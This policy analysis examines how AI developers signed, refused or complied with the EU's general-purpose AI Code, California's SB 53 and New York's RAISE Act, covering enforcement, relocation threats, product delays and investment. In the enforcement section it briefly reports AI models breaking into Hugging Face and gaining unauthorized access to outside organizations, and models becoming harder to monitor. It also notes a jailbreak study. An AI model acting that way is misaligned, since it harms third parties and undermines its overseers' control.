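Most of the large Western AI developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025. All of those signatories were still on the European Commission's public list in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine them. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. By early December 2026, the Commission had demanded information from many companies, but no fine under these rules had been publicly reported, and Meta had faced no visible consequences for refusing.

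### The record by company

| Company | What it signed | How it must show compliance | Enforcement of these rules reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | All three chapters | By following the Code | Formal questions about safety incidents |
| Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI | All three chapters | By following the Code | None that names the company |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | The Code for safety, other means for transparency and copyright | None that names the company |
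| Meta | Nothing | Other means throughout | None that names the company |
| Large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Nothing | Other means, for any model they place on the EU market | None that names the company |

Meta announced that it would not sign and gave reasons. The Chinese developers may never have replied to the invitation, so their absence is weaker evidence of what they think of the Code.

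The less prominent signatories have changed a good deal. On August 4, 2025, the European Commission named 26 full signatories. By April 17, 2026, it had added Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa and dropped Re-AuditIA, bringing the total to 28. On August 1, the day before fines became possible, it listed only 21. Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The list was the same in early September. Eighteen of the original 26 remain, including every large developer in that group.

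The Commission's page gives no reason for the missing names, and no public explanation from the firms has surfaced, but the signing rules allow several possibilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission publishes only the names of signatories that agree to it. Companies that might develop a general-purpose model in future can also sign. Some of the eight may therefore have had no model covered by the rules, and either they or the Commission may have removed their names before enforcement began.

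Until somebody explains the departures, they are hard to count as evidence for either side. Critics could read them as a sign that small firms found the Code too expensive, which would fit their argument about fixed costs. But a firm with a general-purpose model on the EU market keeps its duties under the AI Act after it leaves the Code. It would save money only if proving compliance another way were cheaper, and the Commission predicts the opposite. A firm without such a model had none of these duties in the first place.

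### What a signature changes

The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must tell the Commission's AI Office what measures it has taken and how they satisfy the act. The FAQ suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. xAI loses the benefit of signing only for the two chapters it didn't sign.

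The final text of the Code contains 40 measures, according to EPRS's *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025), a research note for the European Parliament. A company that refuses to sign but follows the Commission's suggestion to carry out a gap analysis still has to read the relevant measures and justify each difference. It can skip a measure it considers pointless if it can show that it meets the underlying duty in another way. That freedom matters little to a company whose practices already resemble the Code, but more to one that objects to a particular chapter, as xAI did.

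The European Commission also promised that, until August 2, 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whether or not their developers signed. A company that signed in July 2025 could therefore implement its commitments gradually, and could also withdraw them.

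Some of the promises were still unclear more than a year later. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Most of the report covers the four roles because it found that they most needed clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist.

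A large company could meet much of Commitment 8 by writing down what its managers already do. If it has no one whose job is to check the risk team's work, it has to hire or reassign someone. How many people count as "appropriate" resources depends on the company's risks and on what the AI Office will accept, so even a signatory could only estimate the cost.

### Reasons for signing and refusing

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on July 18, 2025, that Meta would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in the post, which a law firm's article on Mondaq reproduces. He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

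The Commission disagrees with Kaplan, saying on its questions-and-answers page that the Code does not create or extend obligations or add any burden. In a strict legal sense this must be true, because signing is voluntary. But the act states its duties for the most capable models in a few general phrases, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, while the Code sets out who should do what and when. If a court would accept less than the Code contains, signatories are doing extra work, as Kaplan suggested. Otherwise, the Code only spells out what the law already required. No court has ruled on this, and the Commission has not yet publicly rejected any company's alternative, so this part of the dispute remains open.

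xAI was more selective. In a post on X in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but that other parts of the act and the Code would seriously harm innovation. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. That is an awkward fit with the American debate, where critics mostly attacked the safety requirements. xAI accepted the chapter that most resembles SB 53 and rejected two chapters on subjects that SB 53 hardly touches.

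Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, Alphabet, wrote that the act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI" (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Euronews). He also acknowledged that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than earlier ones. Meta made a similar complaint about innovation but refused to sign. The two companies may have disagreed less about the burden of European regulation than about whether signing would reduce it.

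Both companies also had reasons to exaggerate. The Commission can revise the Code and will review it at least every two years, so a developer that complains loudly in 2025 may get an easier text in 2027. Signatories can also influence how officials apply the Code through a task force they have set up, chaired by the AI Office.

### How much of the Code companies already did

The best evidence on this is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, published on July 11, 2025, the day after the final Code appeared. For each safety measure in the Code's third draft, the researchers looked for relevant passages in safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft,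 Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

This supports the claim that the Code builds largely on existing practice, but it does not mean that most companies already did most of what the draft required. If there were exactly 12 companies and exactly five had a relevant passage for each measure, the average company would have a relevant passage for only about 42% of the measures. The real share could be higher, since five was a minimum, but much of the Code could still be new to a company that had published little.

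Stelling and colleagues also warn that their report does not indicate whether anyone complies with the law. A passage in which a company says it tests for biological risks is relevant to a measure on testing, even if the measure requires more or better tests. Companies also don't always do what they say in their documents. The comparison used the third draft, so it can't show how well the final text matched company practice. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, while the draft had sixteen.

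Of the Code's measures, independent external evaluation most clearly went beyond common practice. Several developers had let outside experts test some of their models before 2025, but the developers chose when to do so and how much access to give. The final safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it internally. A company can skip the external test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find suitable evaluators. OpenAI wrote in its framework only that it "may" seek outside experts' input.

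The exceptions make the extra cost hard to predict. A developer that releases small updates to one model might need an outside evaluation once a year, while one that releases a much more capable model every few months might need outside evaluations constantly. In its first formal questions, the Commission asked, among other things, about the access that companies give outside evaluators, which suggests that this is a problem area.

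Cybersecurity probably also required new work. The FAQ says that companies may need time to implement the Code fully, and gives the security measures in Commitment 6 as its example. Companies already protected their model weights, but the Commission probably would not have picked this example if it thought their protection was good enough. The four-way division of responsibility in Commitment 8 may also have been new to companies that had only a safety team and a board.

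Just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its work matched the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The timing is consistent with OpenAI using most of the grace period, though it may have finished the work earlier and waited to announce it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office called each one a "simple request," a name he considers misleading. The office expected companies to have checked whether the rules covered their models, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic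 risk got additional questions. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before regulators, so it benefits if clients find the requests daunting, but it also saw the office's behavior firsthand.

The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that other developers received no questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She did not name any companies. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

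The Commission also told more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The public list of signatories has 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of these companies were not on it. But Virkkunen said the companies were chosen for these failures, and she did not mention whether they had signed.

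Euractiv had previously found that many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none at all. European compliance costs could therefore look low in the first year partly because companies had not done the required work. The requests may raise those costs without any change in the rules.

If a company ignores a request from the Commission, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company solely for not answering. A company that keeps good records might answer a request in a few days of staff time. One that has to reconstruct where its training data came from could need months, though it should already have done much of that work to meet its existing obligations.

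The most public enforcement has concerned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order." He added that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

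The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act regulates models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI was still testing its models internally. OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the act, Euractiv reported, although California had decided that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

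By late November the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter covers an open letter that urges European leaders to move on from questions to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signers objected that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

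Four months without a fine is not long, and the Commission was still drafting its fining procedures in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can penalize a violation, up to a limit of ten years. A violation from the autumn of 2026 could therefore lead to a fine in the 2030s. Under the draft, companies under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers, which would add legal fees.

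### Meta without the Code

Meta has not given a widely reported account of how it meets the AI Act's duties without the Code. It may have sent the AI Office a full gap analysis, which neither would have to publish. Outsiders can see only that Meta kept releasing advanced models, including Muse Wonder in October 2026, and that the Commission has announced no action against it under these rules.

If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, publishing its weights would probably save the company little or no paperwork under the AI Act. The Act excuses providers of free and open models from part of the documentation if the license is genuinely open and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explained about the previous Muse model. A month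 later, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) said that Meta's obligations in Europe depend on whether it releases Muse Wonder's weights, which it has not decided. That is true only if the model falls below the level of systemic risk.

So far, the public record does not bear out the Commission's warning that non-signatories may face more questions. The two companies that have faced the most public questioning both signed, but their models had just broken into other organizations' systems, and any regulator would have questioned them whether or not they had signed. A fair test would compare the number of requests Meta received, and the hours it spent answering them, with the figures for a signatory of similar size that had no major incident, such as Google. Those figures are not public, so it is unclear whether refusing to sign has created much extra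 work for Meta's lawyers or whether the AI Office has treated Meta like everyone else.

### Do the signatures show that such rules are workable?

Companies had said that safeguards like those in New York's RAISE Act were bad for business or impossible to follow. On August 21, 2025, the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), replied in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* that the signatures on the EU Code showed this "was always a lie." They referred to "dozens of major developers," but the list then had 26 full signatories, of which perhaps seven or eight were major developers. Eight of the small signatories are no longer on the list.

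The signatures are stronger evidence against the claim that compliance is impossible than against the claim that it is bad for business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have lawyers who would have advised them not to sign a Code they could not follow. But the Commission had promised signatories a year of leniency and the freedom to withdraw, so signing in the summer of 2025 carried fairly little risk, even for a company unsure whether it could comply. It is more telling that all of the large signatories were still on the list when the leniency ended on August 2, 2026, because by then they knew much more about the work involved.

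The signatures don't show that compliance costs little, because a company that wanted to sell its models in Europe had to comply with the AI Act whether or not it signed the Code. They show that each company that signed expected the Code to be cheaper or safer than other ways of complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could comply through the Code for €20 million a year or by other means for €25 million. It would sign, and it would also sign if both figures were a hundred times smaller.

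A company's decision to stay in the European market puts an upper limit on its compliance costs, since it would leave if compliance cost more than its European business was worth. For the largest developers, that limit is far too high to be useful. A company can also stay but delay or withhold particular models, a burden that the list of signatories does not show.

Meta's refusal is equally weak evidence for the critics. Meta still has to obey the act, so declining to sign shows only that it preferred another way of proving compliance or wanted to protest publicly. Withdrawing its general-purpose models from Europe would have been stronger evidence of an unbearable burden.

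The Code was also only partly comparable to the bill that Gounardes and Bores were defending. The bill would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and New York's courts could have decided what was unreasonable. The Code also expects signatories to hold back models with unacceptable risks, but each signatory writes its own criteria for what is unacceptable. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define compliance by their own standards, including what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. A company might willingly sign the Code and still fight a law that let a judge review its decision.

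## Have companies left, or kept models out?

OpenAI has twice raised the possibility of leaving a jurisdiction, the European Union in 2023 and California in 2025, and it stayed both times. Elon Musk moved companies from California to Texas, but the reasons he gave were unrelated to AI safety law. Companies have more often reacted to regulation by delaying a product's release in one jurisdiction. The best-known examples are European and mostly involve privacy or competition law.

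### The forecast of an exodus

The boldest prediction about SB 1047 was that it would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries to close or leave the state. This prediction came from Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a short consultants' study dated August 12, 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, publicized the study's conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

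Encina's argument was based on legal uncertainty. SB 1047 was meant to spare start-ups by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Encina thought it was unclear which expenses counted. Encina asked whether a company would have to include researchers' salaries, the cost of data, earlier training runs or, if it fine-tuned someone else's model, what that model had cost. Encina took these questions from an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents.

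Encina cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers found strings of gibberish that made ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots ignore their safety rules. If such attacks were possible, an established developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk.

These are reasonable worries about the bill's text, but they don't support Encina's conclusion. A company unsure of its legal position might hire more lawyers, buy insurance or delay a model, and Encina did not explain why it would move instead. The study contains no survey of companies, no economic model and no estimate of how many would leave. Encina wrote that the potential loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was so young.

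Encina's study gives many figures for what California had to lose, including 111,259 jobs, $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These are totals for a statistical category that covers most research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences. Encina chose it because it includes many AI research companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Even if all of them had worked in California, they would have held only about 4% of those jobs.

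Encina also wrote that California's revenue from capital gains taxes had grown by 32% in ten years, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, but that is an increase of about 132%. CalChamber repeated the error. It also presented the jobs and tax figures as a glimpse of the potential fallout if the companies closed or left, which makes the size of the industry look like a forecast of the loss. If 5% of the jobs in the category had left, California would have lost about 5,600 jobs and $93 million in income tax, but nothing in the study supports 5% over 0.5% or 50%.

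Encina finished the study three days before lawmakers made their main amendments to SB 1047. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still opposed the bill in a letter of August 19, but acknowledged that the amendments were substantial and added flexibility and clarity. SB 53 also avoids Encina's questions about expenses, such as which salaries count, because it measures a model by computing operations instead of cost. The Chamber opposed SB 53 too, but was willing to drop its opposition if lawmakers amended the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

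### Why moving an office changes little

Encina expected other American states to attract companies leaving California, because they already had technology centers and moving there would cost less than moving overseas. It did not consider whether the bill would still apply to a company that moved to Texas. Wiener said it would, because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Lofgren that a company could avoid the duties only by giving up all its business in the state, which he called the fifth largest economy in the world.

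Lofgren had warned of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" in a letter published by the House Science Committee. Where a company is incorporated matters even less than where it is headquartered. OpenAI, for example, is already governed by Delaware corporate law and still has to comply with SB 53.

The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA has no clause limiting the law to companies or models in California. A court would still require some connection between the company and the state, but a developer with millions of Californian users could hardly deny having one.

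SB 53's wording also makes the law hard to avoid by withholding a model from California. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to a third party, and the definition doesn't limit where that party is. Read literally, the law requires the report even if the developer releases the model everywhere except California. A court might not enforce the requirement in that case, because the US Constitution limits how much a state can regulate business outside its borders.

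New York's law is easier to avoid, at least in theory. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the act to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) noted this contrast with California before New York's act was amended. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the clause could help New York defend the act against a claim that it burdens trade between states. A developer could not avoid the act just by moving its offices out of New York. It would also have to give up the state's banks, media companies and millions of other potential customers.

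The EU's duties likewise depend on whether a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may also cover models that a company uses only in-house, so withholding a model from the public may not always avoid these duties.

Moving out of California might reduce a company's obligations under SB 53's whistleblower rules. The rules are part of the state's Labor Code, which mainly protects people who work in California, so they might not protect safety staff in another state. But these rules are a small part of the law, and few companies would relocate a research team to save the cost of an anonymous reporting channel. A company could still move for lower taxes or cheaper housing, or as a protest.

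### Threats and moves

| Date | Who | Threat or move | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Musk, for Tesla | Moving its headquarters to Texas | Housing costs and limited room to grow | Tesla moved |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, for OpenAI | Might "cease operating" in the EU | The planned AI Act | Altman withdrew the threat two days later |
| July 2024 | Musk, for SpaceX and X | Moving their headquarters to Texas | A California law on schools and gender identity | Both moved |
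| August 2024 | OpenAI, according to one anonymous source | Paused talks about more San Francisco offices | Uncertainty about California regulation | A large new office deal by late September |
| September 2025 | OpenAI leaders, according to the Wall Street Journal | Discussed leaving California | Obstacles to the company's restructuring | Agreed to keep its headquarters in the state |

Of these threats, only Altman's remark about Europe was explicitly about an AI law. On May 24, 2023, he said that OpenAI could leave if it could not comply with the planned rules (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). By May 26 he was "excited to continue to operate here" and had no plans to leave (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

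The AI Act was still a draft in 2023, so Altman may have been bargaining over the text. His threat was also conditional, and OpenAI evidently decided it could comply with the final version, since it signed all three chapters of the Code in 2025. Lawmakers changed the draft before adopting it, so his original objection may still have been valid.

OpenAI was more careful in California. Its letter *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave and quoted Lofgren's warning about other firms, but didn't threaten that OpenAI itself would move. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* cited an anonymous person familiar with OpenAI's real estate plans, who said the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices, partly because of uncertainty about state regulation.

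Any pause was short. The Real Deal (2024) reported on September 23, six days before Newsom vetoed the bill, that OpenAI had subleased a 315,000-square-foot building in San Francisco. An unnamed source called it the city's biggest office lease of the year. OpenAI may have expected the veto when it took the space.

The 2025 dispute was about charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, was reviewing its plan to restructure its for-profit business. SFist (2025) reported that labor and nonprofit groups opposed the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that company leaders discussed leaving if the state obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. SB 53 was then in its final legislative stage, but OpenAI's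 leaders were reportedly worried about the restructuring.

On October 27, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new for-profit company in California. In return, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California."

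OpenAI's commitment to stay in California is subject to the nonprofit's mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law, and the nonprofit only has to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI also needed the attorney general's cooperation, so its promise doesn't prove that it found SB 53 acceptable. But the agreement does give a reason why an AI company might put up with a good deal of regulation. It says that OpenAI was able to grow in large part because being based in California gave it access to talent and ideas.

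OpenAI kept expanding in San Francisco after SB 53 took effect. In March 2026 it subleased about 280,000 more square feet there, bringing its total in the city to over one million, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (2026). CoStar News (2026) reported that in February OpenAI also added about 223,000 square feet in Bellevue, near Seattle, where it previously had about 49,000.

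OpenAI's growing workforce explains both leases, so the Bellevue office need not be the start of a gradual departure from California. The company reportedly planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Engineers in Bellevue also work on models that SB 53 covers, so hiring them there would be a poor way to avoid the law. Office space is only a rough guide to a company's intentions, but OpenAI was not shrinking in California.

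Musk's companies did leave California, but the reasons he gave were unrelated to AI regulation. When he announced Tesla's move in 2021, he complained that employees could not afford houses near its Bay Area factory and that there was little room to expand. In July 2024 he said that SpaceX and X would leave because of a new state law that bars schools from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. Tesla also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas that summer, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package in a corporate law case.

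SB 1047 was pending when Musk announced the SpaceX and X moves, but six weeks later he wrote that California should probably pass the bill. His AI company, xAI, has since published a framework stating that it complies with SB 53.

Wiener told Lofgren that whenever California passed laws to protect the public, including its data privacy law, people had predicted that companies would leave and had "consistently" been wrong. This is his impression, since he gave no count of companies before and after the privacy law. He might also have missed small companies that left without making the news.

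### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Lofgren also feared that companies might keep their offices in a place whose rules they disliked but withhold products there. She cited Meta's July 2024 announcement that it would not release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. She attributed that decision to Europe's "precautionary rules."

The precedent doesn't fit SB 1047 very well. Meta blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment in general, and its main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators, over whether it could train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta later wrote the exclusion into its license, which barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the multimodal Llama 3.2 models directly but let them use products that others built with the models.

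Other well-known European delays also had little to do with AI safety law:

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Privacy |
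| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition |

All of these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Disputes already under way are a more likely explanation than a duty to document models. In Italy, for example, the regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing people's data. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a broader study that also pointed to privacy law. Companies might still have held products back in anticipation of the AI Act's duties, especially in 2024, when the act was already final.

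These cases still support part of the critics' argument, because they show that large companies will keep a product out of a market of about 450 million people, at least for a few months, when they think the legal risk is high enough. The type of rule seems to matter. Privacy law can prevent a company from using the data its product depends on, and European competition law can require Apple to open features of the iPhone to rivals. SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish documents, which is rarely a reason to leave a market.

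The AI Act became more like those other laws in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models before their release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer that expects a long evaluation might launch in the United States first, even if its paperwork is ready.

The act may not explain every later delay, though. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes one such delay. A company may give some governments or customers early access to a powerful model for security or commercial reasons, or because it has too few chips to serve everyone at once. The length of a delay doesn't show whether the law or one of these other reasons caused it.

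### Why a delay under SB 53 would be hard to see

European delays are easy to notice because the product is already on sale elsewhere. SB 53 would rarely create such a gap, because a developer whose transparency report is late has good reason to postpone the launch everywhere. Californians would get the model on the same day as everyone else, so comparing release dates across regions would not reveal the delay.

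A company also doesn't have to tell the state that it held a model back, or why. Suppose a model is ready on March 1 but its transparency report isn't finished until March 8, and engineers use the extra week to fix bugs. The company could truthfully say either that the law delayed the model by a week or that it spent the week improving the model. Only internal records would show whether the company would have launched on March 1 without the law.

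Withholding a model from California alone would be much easier to notice, because a tenth of the country's population would lose access to it. A company that did this to protest SB 53 would also want people to know why. Apple and Meta publicly blamed European regulation for their delays, which put pressure on the regulators.

The most closely examined release under SB 53, that of GPT-5.3-Codex, drew the opposite complaint, that OpenAI had launched the model too soon.

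## Has AI development slowed, and could these laws be the cause?

The available figures show no lasting slowdown in AI development since SB 53 took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic release models every few weeks, and American AI companies raised more venture capital in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. SB 53 and the Code are therefore unlikely to have done large, immediate damage. They may still have slowed the industry's growth, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them.

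### The pace of releases

OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model about every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January 1 and September 22, 2026. Anthropic sped up from a model every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days after that.

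A company can release more models without making faster progress, for example by splitting one large improvement into three small ones. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that frequent releases can "mechanically" look like faster progress. It found that growth in the best score on its index, which combines results from many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53 or the Commission published the Code.

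One unofficial tracker does show a slowdown. It averages the time between models that set a new benchmark record, using the last five records. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026, according to Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). The rise came just after SB 53 took effect, which could suggest that the law caused it, but a single slow month can move an average of five gaps considerably, and 28 days is still less than a fifth of the late-2024 figure.

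Short lulls are even weaker evidence. Siegler (2026) wrote on August 19 in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused." He mentioned things that might be slowing it, including a White House plan to vet models before release. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the same week. Sam Altman attributed the burst partly to people returning from summer vacation, according to IT之家's summary of a CNBC report (2026).

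### Investment and new companies

The table's national figures come from PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. California's share of the money and deals comes from Axios (2026), except for the latest share, which comes from *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley. Only the two rows labeled "AI" are limited to AI companies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
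|---|---|---|---|---|
| US venture capital | $166 billion | $215 billion | $319 billion | $413 billion |
| US venture capital for AI | $71 billion | $116 billion | $209 billion | $356 billion |
| Number of US AI deals | 4,965 | 5,840 | 6,827 | 3,258 |
| US rounds under $100 million, total value | – | About $94 billion | About $106 billion | $51 billion |
| California's share of US venture capital | 46.9% | 54.2% | 62% | Over 75% (January to August) |
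| California's share of US deals | 29.1% | 31.7% | 31.5% | – |

California's share of investment is more informative than the national total because it compares California with states in the same boom. If SB 53 had driven investors out of California, that share should have fallen, but it rose sharply. The increase is evidence against the predicted exodus, but much weaker evidence about whether the law slows development everywhere, because investors can't avoid SB 53 by funding companies in other states.

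A few very large rounds also account for much of the increase. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 equaled about two-thirds of all venture capital that Bay Area companies raised that quarter. Investors had committed $15 billion of it earlier. California's share of deals hardly changed in 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites a review that found start-ups were beginning to spread across the country, while over 70% of North American AI venture funding still went to the Bay Area.

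The evidence on new companies is more mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of newly funded AI companies worldwide rose 71% in 2025. A summary of the index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), reports 1,953 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. PitchBook estimates that 5,674 American companies in all industries raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, putting the year on pace for a record.

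However, the number of AI deals in that half-year was slightly less than half of the 2025 total, and so was the money in rounds under $100 million. The latest counts may rise as more deals are reported. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a worldwide drop in the number of deals, which a California law could hardly have caused. The 2026 boom consists mostly of much larger investments in companies that were already large.

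The share of venture capital going to rounds under $100 million fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A critic could attribute the shift toward larger rounds to fixed compliance costs, but the price of computing is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic needs far more computing than a company that sells scheduling software.

None of these counts isolates new frontier developers. PitchBook points out that founders can now build on existing models without training their own, and companies that do so have no duties under SB 53. There could therefore be a record number of start-ups even as fewer people try to compete with OpenAI.

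### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 in the offering and ended the day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

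Anthropic is a large frontier developer based in San Francisco that signed the whole EU Code, so the listing shows that a company under these rules can attract enormous investment. It doesn't show how much investors would have paid without the rules. If they took half a percent off the price because of compliance and possible delays, the discount would be about $9 billion. Anthropic's value fell by some $260 billion between midday and the close on its first day, so a discount that small would be undetectable.

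Anthropic is also unusual because it endorsed SB 53 and had already succeeded when the law took effect. Its listing therefore provides little evidence about the law's effect on a company that might have failed or never started.

### The missing comparison

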